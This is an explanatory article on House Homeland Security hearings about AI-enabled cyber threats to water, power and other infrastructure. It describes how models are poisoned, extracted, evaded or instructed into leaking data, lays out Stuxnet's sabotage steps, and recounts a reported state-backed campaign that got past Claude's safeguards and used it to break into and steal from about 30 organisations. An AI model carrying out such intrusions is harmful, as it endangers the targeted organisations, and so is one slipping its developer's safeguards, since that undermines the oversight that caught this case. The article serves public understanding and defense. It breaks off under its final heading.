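# House Homeland Security Committee hearings on AI-enabled cyber threats to critical infrastructure, 2023–2026

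## The committee, CISA and the systems at risk

The US House Committee on Homeland Security oversees the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the companies and local governments that run power, water and similar services defend theirs. Since 2023 the committee has held about a dozen hearings that bear on how artificial intelligence changes both attacks on such systems and their defense.

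### What the committee can do

The House formed the panel as a temporary select committee and made it permanent in January 2005, according to Roll Call's *Steering Committee taps Garbarino to serve as Homeland Security chair* (2025). House Rule X, which divides subjects among the committees, gives it jurisdiction over overall homeland security policy, the management of the Department of Homeland Security and a list of the department's functions. That list includes cybersecurity but not artificial intelligence, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Committee on Homeland Security*.

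The committee can therefore write bills about what CISA does and whom it helps. The House passed two such bills on November 17, 2025, but both still needed Senate approval. One would renew a grant program for state and local cyber defense, including the defense of systems that use AI. The other would require the federal government to assess Chinese threats to US infrastructure. Other committees also handle cybersecurity bills. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, H.R. 5079, a cybersecurity bill introduced in September 2025, went to Homeland Security and also to the Oversight, Intelligence, Energy and Commerce, Armed Services, and Judiciary committees.

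The committee can press an AI company for answers, but it cannot make the company change a product without a new law. Its chair can issue subpoenas after notifying the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, one of the committee's six subcommittees, handles most of the work on this subject. It oversees CISA and the cyber operations of the rest of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Announces Rep. Ogles to Lead Cybersecurity Subcommittee* (2025).

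Republicans have held the majority since January 2023. Mark Green of Tennessee chaired the full committee from then until he left Congress on July 20, 2025, the Washington Examiner reported in *Andrew Garbarino selected as Homeland Security Committee chairman to succeed Mark Green* (2025). Andrew Garbarino of New York, who had chaired the subcommittee since January 2023, succeeded Green, and Andy Ogles of Tennessee became subcommittee chairman on November 18, 2025. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, a Democrat, has been the full committee's ranking member throughout. Eric Swalwell of California was the subcommittee's ranking member from early 2023 until he resigned from Congress in 2026. Delia Ramirez of Illinois succeeded him on April 28, 2026, CyberScoop reported in *Rep. Delia Ramirez takes over as top House cybersecurity Dem*. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Thompson is in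 line to chair the committee in the new Congress, Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*.

### What a hearing record is worth

The majority invites most of the witnesses. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if it asks, but some committees consider that right satisfied if the chair allows it one witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

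Each witness should file a prepared statement at least 48 hours before the hearing, under the *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress*, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). At the hearing, the witness gives a short oral version, and members then question the panel for five minutes each, alternating between the parties where practicable. The chair may put witnesses under oath but does not have to, so a given piece of testimony may not have been sworn. Members have ten business days after the hearing to send written questions for the record, though perhaps few do. The printed record of the December 17, 2025 hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists follow-up questions to all four witnesses, all from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat.

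A hearing record shows what a company or agency was prepared to say in public on a given day, including its positions and promises, and sometimes contains the first detailed account of an incident. It is poor evidence of how large a threat is, because nobody runs tests at a hearing and five minutes leaves little time to examine a statistic. If a witness testifies that AI has halved the time an intruder needs, the transcript establishes only that the witness said so, and the claim itself needs other evidence.

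The House Homeland Security Committee's *Considering DHS’ and CISA’s Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists four witnesses for the December 2023 hearing on securing AI. They came from Protect AI, IBM Consulting, Hitachi Vantara and SentinelOne, which all sell technology or security services. Two years later, the witnesses came from Anthropic, Google, an encryption company and an investment firm. People in these jobs often know the most, because they clean up after break-ins or build the models, but they also stand to gain if Congress shares their view of the danger. Witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal contracts and payments from foreign governments, and whether they are officers or advisers of an organization with an interest in the subject. They need not disclose sales to a private hospital or power company. The committee's *Not If, But When*,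 a hearing announced for December 10, 2026, has a somewhat more mixed panel, with an industrial-security company and a trade coalition beside a policy researcher from the AI Now Institute.

### What CISA can and cannot require

Congress created CISA in 2018 through a bill by Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the committee, with bipartisan support, as Thompson (2025) recalled in *Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*. The agency publishes warnings, scans the networks of operators who ask, and keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists software flaws that intruders are known to be using.

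CISA has much more authority over federal agencies than over anyone else. It can order a civilian agency to install a patch, the software change that removes a vulnerability, by a fixed date, but it has no general power to order a private utility to do the same. For utilities, the catalog is advice. CISA can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device so that it can warn the owner. A 2022 law also directs it to write a rule requiring operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

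Where binding security standards exist, they come mostly from other regulators, such as the Transportation Security Administration for pipelines and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for the high-voltage grid. Water systems face fewer binding requirements. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their cyber risks but does not specify what they must fix.

CISA can demand little from companies, so it depends on what they volunteer. This makes the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 important. Speakers at the hearings often call the law "CISA 2015", although it did not create the agency. A company that notices an attack may hold data that would help others spot the same intruder, such as the address the attack came from or a sample of the malicious code. Its lawyers may advise against sharing that data for fear of lawsuits or a privacy complaint.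 The law protects companies that share it for cybersecurity purposes and follow certain rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, told the December 2025 hearing that the protections were necessary for a full understanding of the risk and for cooperation between government and industry. The law will lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it, and CISA, which would receive much of the data, has lost nearly a third of its staff.

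### Why utilities are hard to defend

The US government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, health care and communications, because their failure would endanger the whole country. Private companies and local governments run most of this infrastructure.

Much of the weakness comes from the water systems' small size. The country has roughly 50,000 community systems, and most serve a few thousand people or fewer. Such a system may have only a handful of employees and no computer security specialist. Any money for security comes from the same water bills that pay for pipes and pumps. When Thompson told Starks about Democratic plans for 2027, he singled out water among the "under-resourced sectors."

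Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, poses a separate difficulty. A breach of an office network usually leads to lost data, money or time, but a false command to operational technology can overflow a tank or black out a district. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had shown by 2010 that a cyberattack could cause physical damage.

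Operational technology is also slower to patch. An office can restart its laptops overnight to install a patch, but a water treatment plant has to keep running, so its patches wait for planned maintenance. Some controllers stay in service for decades, long after the manufacturer has stopped writing patches for them. Many older controllers carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. Their main protection is separation from the office network and the internet, and every connection that lets an engineer or supplier log in remotely weakens that separation.

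### Volt Typhoon

Hackers were a danger to critical infrastructure even without AI. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of US communications, energy, transportation and water operators. The group had kept access to some of those networks for at least five years.

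The group typically entered through flaws in routers, firewalls and other internet-facing devices. It then logged in with stolen passwords and used the administrative tools already on the machines, so antivirus software had little to detect. The three agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to move from office networks into operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis.

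That judgment about intent is an inference based largely on the choice of targets. A water or power network holds little worth spying on, so disruption is the likelier purpose. The argument is persuasive for a small water utility but weaker for a telephone company, whose network is worth spying on. The agencies publicly described the group's access but did not report that it had shut off anyone's water or power.

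### The steps of an attack

Intrusions differ, but most pass through some version of the following sequence. AI could help both sides at every step, though not equally.

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker collects staff names, suppliers and exposed devices. AI can sift far more of this material than a person could, and a utility can use it to search for its own exposed devices first.
2. Phishing: a deceptive message gets an employee to hand over a password or open a malicious file. A language model can write a fluent message tailored to each recipient, while mail filters built on similar models look for the signs of fraud.
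3. Finding a flaw: the attacker looks for a vulnerability in software that the target runs, ideally a zero-day, one that the maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. An AI model that reads code well can find such flaws for whoever points it at the code, so much depends on whether the maker or the attacker looks first.
4. Exploiting it: the attacker writes an exploit, code that turns the flaw into a way in. AI can shorten that work, and it can also help the maker write and test a patch.
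5. Moving through the network: from the first machine the intruder works toward more valuable ones, such as the controllers at a plant. An AI agent, a model that carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction, could do this without waiting for a person's instructions, while monitoring software can flag an accountant's login at a pumping station.
6. Causing an effect: the intruder steals data, locks files for ransom or sends a harmful command to equipment. AI might explain an unfamiliar plant's manuals to an attacker, or show an operator that the sensor readings no longer match the commands.

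Attackers skip steps when they can. Volt Typhoon, for example, relied mainly on exposed devices and stolen passwords and had little need for phishing. Finishing one step quickly also doesn't speed up the others. Even if AI writes a patch in an hour, the patch doesn't protect a plant until the plant installs it. An intruder who gets through a firewall just as quickly may still not know which valves are critical.

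### The hearings

The table lists the hearings most relevant to AI, cyberattacks and infrastructure. "Subcommittee" means the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. Congress Docket's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection*, an independent tracker, lists most of the subcommittee's sessions from 2025 on. In very long titles, a short description in brackets replaces the second half.

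| Date | Title | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 12, 2023 | Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence | Subcommittee |
| May 22, 2024 | Advancing Innovation (AI): Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Defend and Secure the Homeland | Full committee |
| Jan 22, 2025 | Unconstrained Actors: Assessing Global Cyber Threats to the Homeland | Full committee |
| May 15, 2025 | In Defense of Defensive Measures (renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law) | Subcommittee |
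| May 28, 2025 | Innovation Nation: Leveraging Technology to Secure Cyberspace and Streamline Compliance | Field hearing, San Francisco Bay Area |
| Jun 12, 2025 | Security to Model: Securing Artificial Intelligence to Strengthen Cybersecurity | Subcommittee |
| Jul 22, 2025 | Fully Operational: Stuxnet 15 Years Later and the Evolution of Cyber Threats to Critical Infrastructure | Subcommittee |
| Dec 17, 2025 | The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape: Examining Opportunities, Vulnerabilities, and the Future of Cybersecurity | Subcommittee, jointly with the oversight subcommittee |
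| Jan 13, 2026 | Defense through Offense (US cyber operations against foreign attackers) | Subcommittee |
| Mar 17, 2026 | DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics (security risks of Chinese AI and robots) | Subcommittee |
| Apr 29, 2026 | Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems (the department's role in protecting communications and IT) | Subcommittee |
| May 21, 2026 | State and Local Cybersecurity: Escalating Threats, Federal Partnership, and the Resilience of America's Communities | Subcommittee |
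| Jun 4, 2026 | The AI Security Landscape (the most capable AI models, AI agents and coding tools) | Subcommittee |
| Dec 10, 2026 (scheduled) | Not If, But When: Frontier AI, Encryption Risks, and America's Readiness for a Major Incident | Subcommittee |

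## 2023–2024: Forecasts of what AI would do for attackers and defenders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. On December 12, the cybersecurity subcommittee met to ask what the order required of the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and few people had good data on how criminals or spies were using such tools. Much of what the witnesses said about attackers was therefore forecast, as it was when the full committee took up AI on May 22, 2024.

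### The order and CISA's roadmap

Andrew Garbarino, then the subcommittee's chairman, opened the December hearing by saying that the order required DHS and CISA both to make AI itself secure and to find ways to use it for cyber defense, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CISA had to assess AI risks in each infrastructure sector and support red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. DHS had to run a pilot of AI tools to find and fix flaws on federal networks.

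CISA had published its own AI roadmap in November. Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, said its main lines of effort were to use AI responsibly in the agency's own work, help secure AI systems, protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI, cooperate with other agencies and countries, and hire people who understand the technology. CISA and its British counterpart had also issued guidelines for secure AI development, together with agencies from 16 other countries.

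Garbarino and the ranking member, Eric Swalwell, wanted CISA to fit AI into its existing programs, such as "secure by design," which holds that software makers should prevent whole classes of flaws instead of leaving users to patch them one by one. Garbarino's reason was that AI is, at its core, software.

### Four forecasts about attackers

Alex Stamos, the Democrats' witness, gave the most detailed forecasts. He had run security at Yahoo and Facebook and had joined SentinelOne, which sells AI-based defenses, about a month earlier. "We're kind-of losing," he told the subcommittee about the situation at the time. He said extortion gangs had reached a level of skill that, four or five years earlier, he had seen only in state hackers. They regularly demanded $40 million to $60 million, and he estimated that American companies were paying them more than $2 billion a year.

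Stamos expected AI to speed up the exploitation of newly published flaws. When a software maker announces a vulnerability and releases a patch, attackers race to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch. Gangs already scanned billions of internet-facing services with human-written scripts, and AI could take over the steps that still needed a person. This was a cautious forecast, since it only made an existing practice faster, but faster exploitation would increase the risk to a water plant that installs patches only during planned maintenance.

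Stamos also predicted that attackers would routinely create exploits from compiled programs. Companies usually sell software as machine code, which is very hard for people to read, and keep the source code private. Finding a flaw in machine code and writing a reliable exploit for it required specialists. Stamos pointed to early research in which AI had done this with little human guidance. The first AI-developed zero-day exploit attributed to criminals came in 2026.

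The forecast that most alarmed members was of malware that needs no human direction. Malware often contacts a server to receive its operators' commands, and defenders can look for that traffic or block it. An air gap, the complete separation of a network from the outside, should prevent it. Stuxnet overcame the air gap at Iran's Natanz plant because its makers knew the network's layout in detail. Stamos feared malware that could work out the layout for itself, choose its own exploits and take down a power grid. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how such malware would cross an air gap. Stamos answered that people make mistakes, such as plugging in a phone to charge.

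He had little evidence for this forecast. He cited a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which computers attacked one another without human help, but the organizers had written the target programs for the contest. A capable language model also needed far more computing power in 2023 than a typical plant controller has. In the spying campaign disclosed in 2025, an AI agent did much of the hacking, but people chose the targets and the model ran on its developer's servers.

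Stamos also said that criminals were already using language models to write phishing emails and negotiate ransoms, which helped those whose English was poor.

Stamos thought these changes together might leave small groups of experienced people supervising AI agents for both attackers and defenders. When Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked whether the side with the smartest AI would win, Stamos said that was "absolutely accurate."

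### The defenders' head start

Stamos was nevertheless "very positive" about AI's effect on security. Security companies had spent a decade researching and investing in defensive AI, so he thought defenders might have the advantage for now. He did not think attackers would take long to catch up.

His stronger argument was that AI could help organizations that cannot hire specialists. At Facebook he had employed malware engineers and analysts who read Chinese and Russian, but an ordinary insurance company cannot hire such a team. With AI, one of its regular IT workers could ask in plain English which computers had contacted a secure network in the last eight hours, or what a suspicious program does. As Miller (2023) observed in *Transcript*, the discussion kept returning to small businesses and local governments. They stood to gain most from this kind of help.

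By Stamos's own account, defenders were losing even after a decade of investment. He also conceded that defensive AI was "not super inventive yet" and still struggled to notice new kinds of attacks. Ian Swanson, the chief executive of the security company Protect AI, was less hopeful than Stamos when Garbarino asked whether defense would progress faster than offense. Swanson expected give-and-take and thought it would be hard to stay ahead.

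### Doubts about controls on a few companies

Stamos called it misguided to assume, as many proposals for regulating AI did, that a handful of large American companies would dominate the technology and that the government could prevent misuse by regulating them. His students at Stanford built generative models as class projects, and volunteers were improving open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that can refuse a criminal's request on its own service cannot supervise a model on the criminal's computer. He preferred to regulate harm where it occurs, for example by punishing an insurer's discrimination whether or not a model was involved.

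The argument depends on how far freely available models lag behind the best ones, and on whether the difference matters for hacking. Controls on leading companies would achieve little if a student's model could write exploits as well as theirs, but might give defenders months or years if only the leading models could do it. Stamos did not estimate the gap. Class projects show that knowledge has spread, but they are weaker evidence of what the models can do. He did accept some oversight, telling Jackson Lee that the government should keep its hands around "some of the really high-end models" and help protect them from theft.

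Garbarino later asked Swanson in writing how CISA should protect infrastructure against malicious use of small and open-source models, and whether it had the staff to do so. Swanson had not replied when the committee printed the record.

### Attacks on AI systems

Much of the December hearing concerned a separate danger: an attacker can tamper with the AI that a water utility uses, and may not need AI to do it. Members moved between this subject and the use of AI to break into utilities, sometimes within one question, although the defenses differ. Faster patching helps against AI-enabled break-ins, but to guard against tampering, a utility has to know which models it runs, what data went into them and who can change them.

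Debbie Taylor Moore, who led security consulting at IBM, described three ways to attack a model. In poisoning, the attacker alters the data the model learns from. In extraction, the attacker steals the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. In evasion, the attacker changes the input so that the model misjudges it, for example by disguising malicious code as harmless. IBM's researchers had also used ordinary English instructions to make language models leak confidential information and write malicious code.

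Swanson applied the problem to pipelines. Operators use AI for predictive maintenance, which warns them when a pump seal or valve is likely to fail. An attacker who manipulated the model could suppress warnings about pressure until the equipment broke. Swanson offered this as a scenario and cited no actual case. He also described a real vulnerability that researchers had found through a bug bounty program, which pays people to find flaws. The vulnerability was critical and affected a model registry, where an organization stores its models. An intruder could have altered or stolen the models or moved on to other systems.

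Swanson doubted that any company or agency could tell Congress which models it used, what data they processed and who had worked on them. He proposed a "machine learning bill of materials," a standard list of each system's data, algorithms and training process, much of which existing lists of software components leave out. His company sold software that compiles such lists. The proposal was also his response to Garbarino's view of AI as software, since a model's behavior depends on its data as well as its code, and inspecting the code alone can miss the problem. The list makes sense as a first step because organizations can't protect models they have forgotten about, but it would not fix any problems by itself.

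The hearing record contains three different versions of one of his statistics. His prepared statement cited an industry report that nearly 80 percent of AI, analytics and "big data" systems used open-source software. In his oral testimony, he said that 80 percent of the components of AI were open-source. Lee then recalled him as saying that 80 percent of open-source software was at risk, the only one of the three claims that would be alarming in itself, and he corrected her.

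Timothy O'Neill, the security chief of Hitachi Vantara, worried more about duplicated rules. Hitachi makes railcars and grid equipment, and its manufacturing units already worked with the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office. He wanted CISA to advise such offices on threats and leave testing facilities and risk frameworks to the agencies that already had them. Moore supported a larger role for CISA in testing, but said it was short of AI expertise "like everyone else." She thought fixing a flaw in a model would be harder than finding it, because security staff would need help from the data scientists who understood how the model worked.

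### What the companies measured

Moore supplied the hearing's main figures on defense. Security operations centers, the teams that watch networks and investigate alerts, deal mostly with false alarms. Moore wrote in her prepared statement that, in certain cases, IBM's managed security service had used AI to close 70 percent of alerts automatically and to speed up threat resolution by more than 50 percent within a year. She repeated the numbers in later written answers but omitted "in certain cases," which made results from selected cases appear general.

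IBM did not tell the committee how many customers these cases covered or how often the automatic closures were correct. The 70 percent would include both harmless alerts and any real intrusions the system dismissed by mistake.

Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the May 2024 hearing that AI reduced the 59 billion events the company collected on its own networks each day to 26,000 alerts, and then to 75 that needed further analysis (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Advancing Innovation (AI)*, 2025). He said customers who used the same system had cut their average response time from two or three days to under two hours.

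Sikorski said that intruders now stole data within a day in almost half of the cases his company investigated, compared with more than a week a few years before. A two-hour response could stop many of them, so the second figure matters if it is right. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison of the company's own customers, with no similar group that went without the product, and customers often reorganize their security teams when they buy a new system. The reduction from 59 billion to 75 shows how much work the system saves, but not how many attacks were among the events it discarded.

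### Phishing and a test of the claim

Sikorski also told the committee that AI had removed the bad grammar and typing errors that used to give phishing emails away, "enabling click-through rates to skyrocket." He gave no click-through rates in his prepared statement. Jackson Lee cited a report of a 1,265 percent increase in malicious phishing emails in a year and suggested that generative AI might have contributed. That figure counts emails, so it doesn't measure whether people were more likely to fall for them, and a rise after ChatGPT's release does not prove that ChatGPT caused it.

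Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this on people six months later in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded who clicked a link in the email they received.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12% |
| Personalized message by human experts | 54% |
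| Personalized message by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalized message by AI with human help | 56% |

For the third group, an AI tool searched the internet for information about each person and used it to write a personalized message. The information was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases.

With about 25 people per group, the difference between 54 and 56 percent could easily be chance, but the gap between those rates and 12 percent is unlikely to be. The result supports part of Sikorski's claim. AI-written messages did far better than generic ones but no better than a skilled person's, so the gain came from personalization, not from any special persuasiveness of AI. AI reduces the labor of personalizing messages, so a criminal who once had to research each victim by hand can now send tailored messages to thousands. The participants had volunteered for a study, and a click is only the first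 step of a break-in, so the results do not show that half of a real company's staff would hand over their passwords.

Ajay Amlani similarly said at the May hearing that AI gave inexperienced criminals easy tools for sophisticated fraud, including forged images and voices (deepfakes) that people could no longer recognize as fake. Amlani was an executive at iProov, an identity-verification company that sold technology for detecting deepfakes.

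### Civil liberties

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, was the only witness in May who did not work for a technology company. He was more concerned with whether the government's AI worked and whom it harmed than with how fast the government adopted it. He argued that careless use of AI endangers security as well as rights, because a system that produces many false alarms can lead investigators to ignore a real threat.

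Laperruque's main example was facial recognition. Its results depend on lighting, camera angle and the photographs used in training, and a federal study had found some systems up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Police had arrested innocent people after false matches. Laperruque wanted independent testing, trained staff and human review before an agency acted on a result. For secret national-security programs, where the public cannot check for these safeguards, he proposed a bipartisan oversight board with access to classified uses of AI.

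His model was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines counterterrorism programs. In 2014 the board reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had produced no meaningful counterterrorism benefit, and Congress ended the program the next year. The precedent suits his purpose because the board examined whether the program worked as well as whether it was legal.

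Cyber defense raises a milder version of the privacy problem. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, asked Sikorski where Palo Alto Networks got the data its AI analyzed. Sikorski replied that much of it came from customers' firewalls and computers, and that it consisted of technical records, not personal information. Higgins said people agree to such sharing by clicking "yes" under terms nobody reads.

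### Keeping water and power running

On February 6, 2024, between the two AI hearings, the subcommittee held one on operational technology in the water sector. Ten weeks earlier, hackers linked to Iran had taken over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose staff switched the affected station to manual operation. The attackers had probably exploited a weak password on an internet-connected device. They did not need AI to do this, and a more capable model would not have made the break-in much easier.

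Gimenez, too, had wanted to discuss manual operation in December. He assumed that attackers would eventually defeat every automated defense, and he asked whether the country could run its grid and pipelines without computers. Nobody on the panel could tell him that it could. Moore recommended exercises that include suppliers and local emergency services, and said that most security products detect attacks but few help with recovery. O'Neill said that a health insurer where he had once worked had planned to approve every emergency procedure if its computers failed and sort out the bills later, so that no patient would have to wait.

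A power company has a harder time improvising because it may not know how much strain its equipment can take. Troy Demmer, a co-founder of Gecko Robotics, which inspects industrial structures with climbing robots, told the May hearing that inspectors still collected most such data by hand. On one customer's equipment, manual inspection had produced 3,000 measurements and his robots more than 8 million. Demmer was selling the robots, and more measurements do not necessarily lead to better predictions. But his prepared statement raised a practical question that the other testimony had not addressed. He wrote that "today, we don't know" how hard operators could run the backup generators without causing a larger blackout if a cyberattack shut down a major power plant.

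## 2025: Industrial systems and the first reported AI-run spying campaign

On June 12, 2025, the cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on securing AI and using it to strengthen cyber defense. On July 22, it held one on operational technology, fifteen years after researchers discovered Stuxnet. The July witnesses said little about AI, but they explained what an attacker has to know to damage a plant, which helps in judging the AI-run spying campaign that the subcommittee examined in December.

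### What Stuxnet's makers had to know

Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, described the attack step by step in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the printed record of the July hearing. Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Siemens controllers ran centrifuges that spun uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope needed for nuclear fission. On every computer it infected, Stuxnet searched for the Siemens software and a specific set of controllers and other equipment. It spread far beyond Natanz but did no damage where it did not find that equipment.

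The first version of Stuxnet attacked the valves. It spent 30 days recording the plant's normal readings, then closed the exit valves on some centrifuges while gas kept flowing in. The valves stayed shut for two hours, or until the pressure reached five times its normal level. Meanwhile, Stuxnet replayed the recorded readings on the engineers' screens and disabled the safety system that should have shut the machines down. The rising pressure could turn the gas solid and damage the rotors. Stuxnet then let the plant run normally for another 30 days before attacking again.

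The second version of Stuxnet changed how fast the centrifuges spun. For 15 minutes, it raised the frequency that drove them from 1,064 to 1,400 hertz, close to the most they could withstand. Thirteen days later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, which let the separated isotopes mix again. Engineers who inspected the controllers saw a clean copy of the code, and if they loaded new code, Stuxnet infected that too. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, said the attack had reportedly destroyed 1,000 centrifuges.

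To work out these numbers, the attackers had to understand the Siemens software and also know what the Iranian centrifuges were made of, how uranium gas behaves under pressure and how both would respond to each change. They built a copy of the equipment and tested the attack on it. They also needed an insider to carry the code across the plant's air gap.

### Whether AI replaces that knowledge

Most attackers can cause disruption without Stuxnet's precision. Zetter said Iran lacked the skill to build such a weapon but could still disrupt American systems. In 2021, criminals used one employee's password to break into Colonial Pipeline's office network, which required no knowledge of how to pump fuel. The company shut down its 5,500 miles of pipeline for nearly a week because it feared that their ransomware would spread to the pipeline's controls.

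Attackers had also automated some sabotage before today's language models existed. In 2015, hackers manually issued the commands that switched off 60 substations in Ukraine, leaving about a quarter of a million customers without power. The malware they used a year later could open circuit breakers without a person issuing each command.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of the industrial-security company Dragos, was more worried about Pipedream, a set of attack tools that his company and the National Security Agency had found in 2022 before anyone used it. Pipedream could work against power plants, water pumps and the motors in drones, while Stuxnet worked against only one target. Lee said that industrial equipment had become more uniform, so one tool could reach many more systems. If so, attackers already had less need to study each plant separately.

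AI came up mainly in two exchanges with Zetter. Carlos Gimenez asked whether malware could evolve to protect itself as a real virus does. Zetter had seen early signs of this and thought AI made it possible to build more autonomous malware that adapted quickly to its surroundings. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether AI would make tools like Stuxnet too advanced for defenders to keep up with. Zetter agreed, but did not cite a case in which AI had done so.

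The testimony suggests that an attacker who wants to cause precise, lasting and hidden damage still needs detailed knowledge of the plant. The attacker could use a model to explain a controller's manual or sort through stolen engineering drawings, which would save weeks of work. But a model cannot predict how a particular rotor will behave at 1,400 hertz without data about that rotor, and even Stuxnet's makers had to test their predictions. Stopping a plant for a few days requires much less knowledge, and required little even before AI.

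Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, described another kind of knowledge, namely which systems depend on others. In Guam, he said, important American defenses rely on a small power company with few resources. An enemy that understood this could disable the defenses without attacking the military. AI might help more with this than with a centrifuge, because much of the information is in maps, contracts and public documents.

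### Intruders that utilities cannot see

Lee said that most infrastructure operators still could not detect Stuxnet's techniques. He estimated that operators monitored the control networks of only about 10 percent of the country's infrastructure and that about 95 percent of security spending went to office systems, though he called the spending figure anecdotal. His company, Dragos, sells monitoring, so he had an interest in both numbers. He cited the municipal electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which found and removed Volt Typhoon after a federally funded grant paid for Dragos's product. The FBI had already warned the utility that it was probably a target.

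Lee wanted the government to help utilities buy existing products instead of developing its own. Zetter pointed out that this would be difficult for small utilities, which had turned to CISA because they could not afford private help. Many utilities could face this difficulty, since Lee said that 95 to 98 percent of electric and water utilities had less than about $100 million in revenue.

Gleason described how government researchers had used AI for defense. Through CISA's voluntary CyberSentry program, infrastructure companies let the agency place sensors on their networks. In 2022, a new analysis tool from Livermore detected a device on one company's control network that kept contacting an outside server. The device was a Chinese-made security camera. The laboratory then built a machine-learning model to recognize such cameras and found them at most of the participating companies, sometimes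 by the hundreds. Some appeared to be sending encrypted video to servers abroad, and the laboratory's engineers found functions that could have let an intruder into the network.

Livermore's analysts had stopped looking at the program's data on Sunday, two days before the hearing, because their funding agreement expired while the Department of Homeland Security was still processing a new one. Gleason told Eric Swalwell that the sensors were still collecting data but the laboratory could not legally analyze it.

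Most utilities can prepare for known kinds of attack before new ones. Tatyana Bolton, who led a coalition of industrial-security companies, said that most attacks on infrastructure used known methods, sometimes without any changes. Lee recommended five basic controls that the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had chosen after analyzing known industrial attacks. Luttrell asked for a handout for his rural district, and Bolton then told him that CISA had published its own, different list of five.

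### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign. On December 17, the subcommittee and the committee's oversight subcommittee held a joint hearing that dealt largely with the report. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath. His account is in the committee's printed record.

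The group tried to steal information from about 30 organizations, which Graham described as foreign governments and global companies. He reported no attempt to disrupt a utility. The attackers built a system around Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs by itself, and divided the work roughly as follows.

| Stage | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | No reported role | Named the organizations to attack |
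| Reconnaissance | Examined several targets at once and reported the results | Reviewed the results and approved the move to a break-in |
| Break-in | Looked for flaws with existing software tools and tried to exploit them | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Theft | Searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote summaries | Made the final decision on what to take |

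Most of the attempts failed, but a handful succeeded. Anthropic's preliminary estimate was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

The attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards, but one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems raised an alarm and employees investigated. The company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, based on the network the group used to hide its location, the targets it chose, and its working hours, which matched the Chinese workday, lunch breaks and national holidays.

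Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why detection had taken two weeks. He thought a request to look for vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. But defenders make the same request every day, and a model that refused it would be of little use to them. Luttrell asked what would happen if attackers no longer needed people but the company still needed people to catch them. Graham answered that he was optimistic about using AI for detection too. Royal Hansen of Google added that automated systems had protected Gmail without human involvement for almost a decade.

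Some statements at the hearing went further than Graham's evidence. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the oversight subcommittee, said the campaign showed that complex attacks could run with "little to no human interaction." Graham wrote in his prepared statement that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. Magaziner called it an attack on American organizations, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor on the panel, also wrote of targets across the United States. Graham's description does not establish that. The "global company" he mentioned may be American, but he did not name any victims.

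### What the percentage measures

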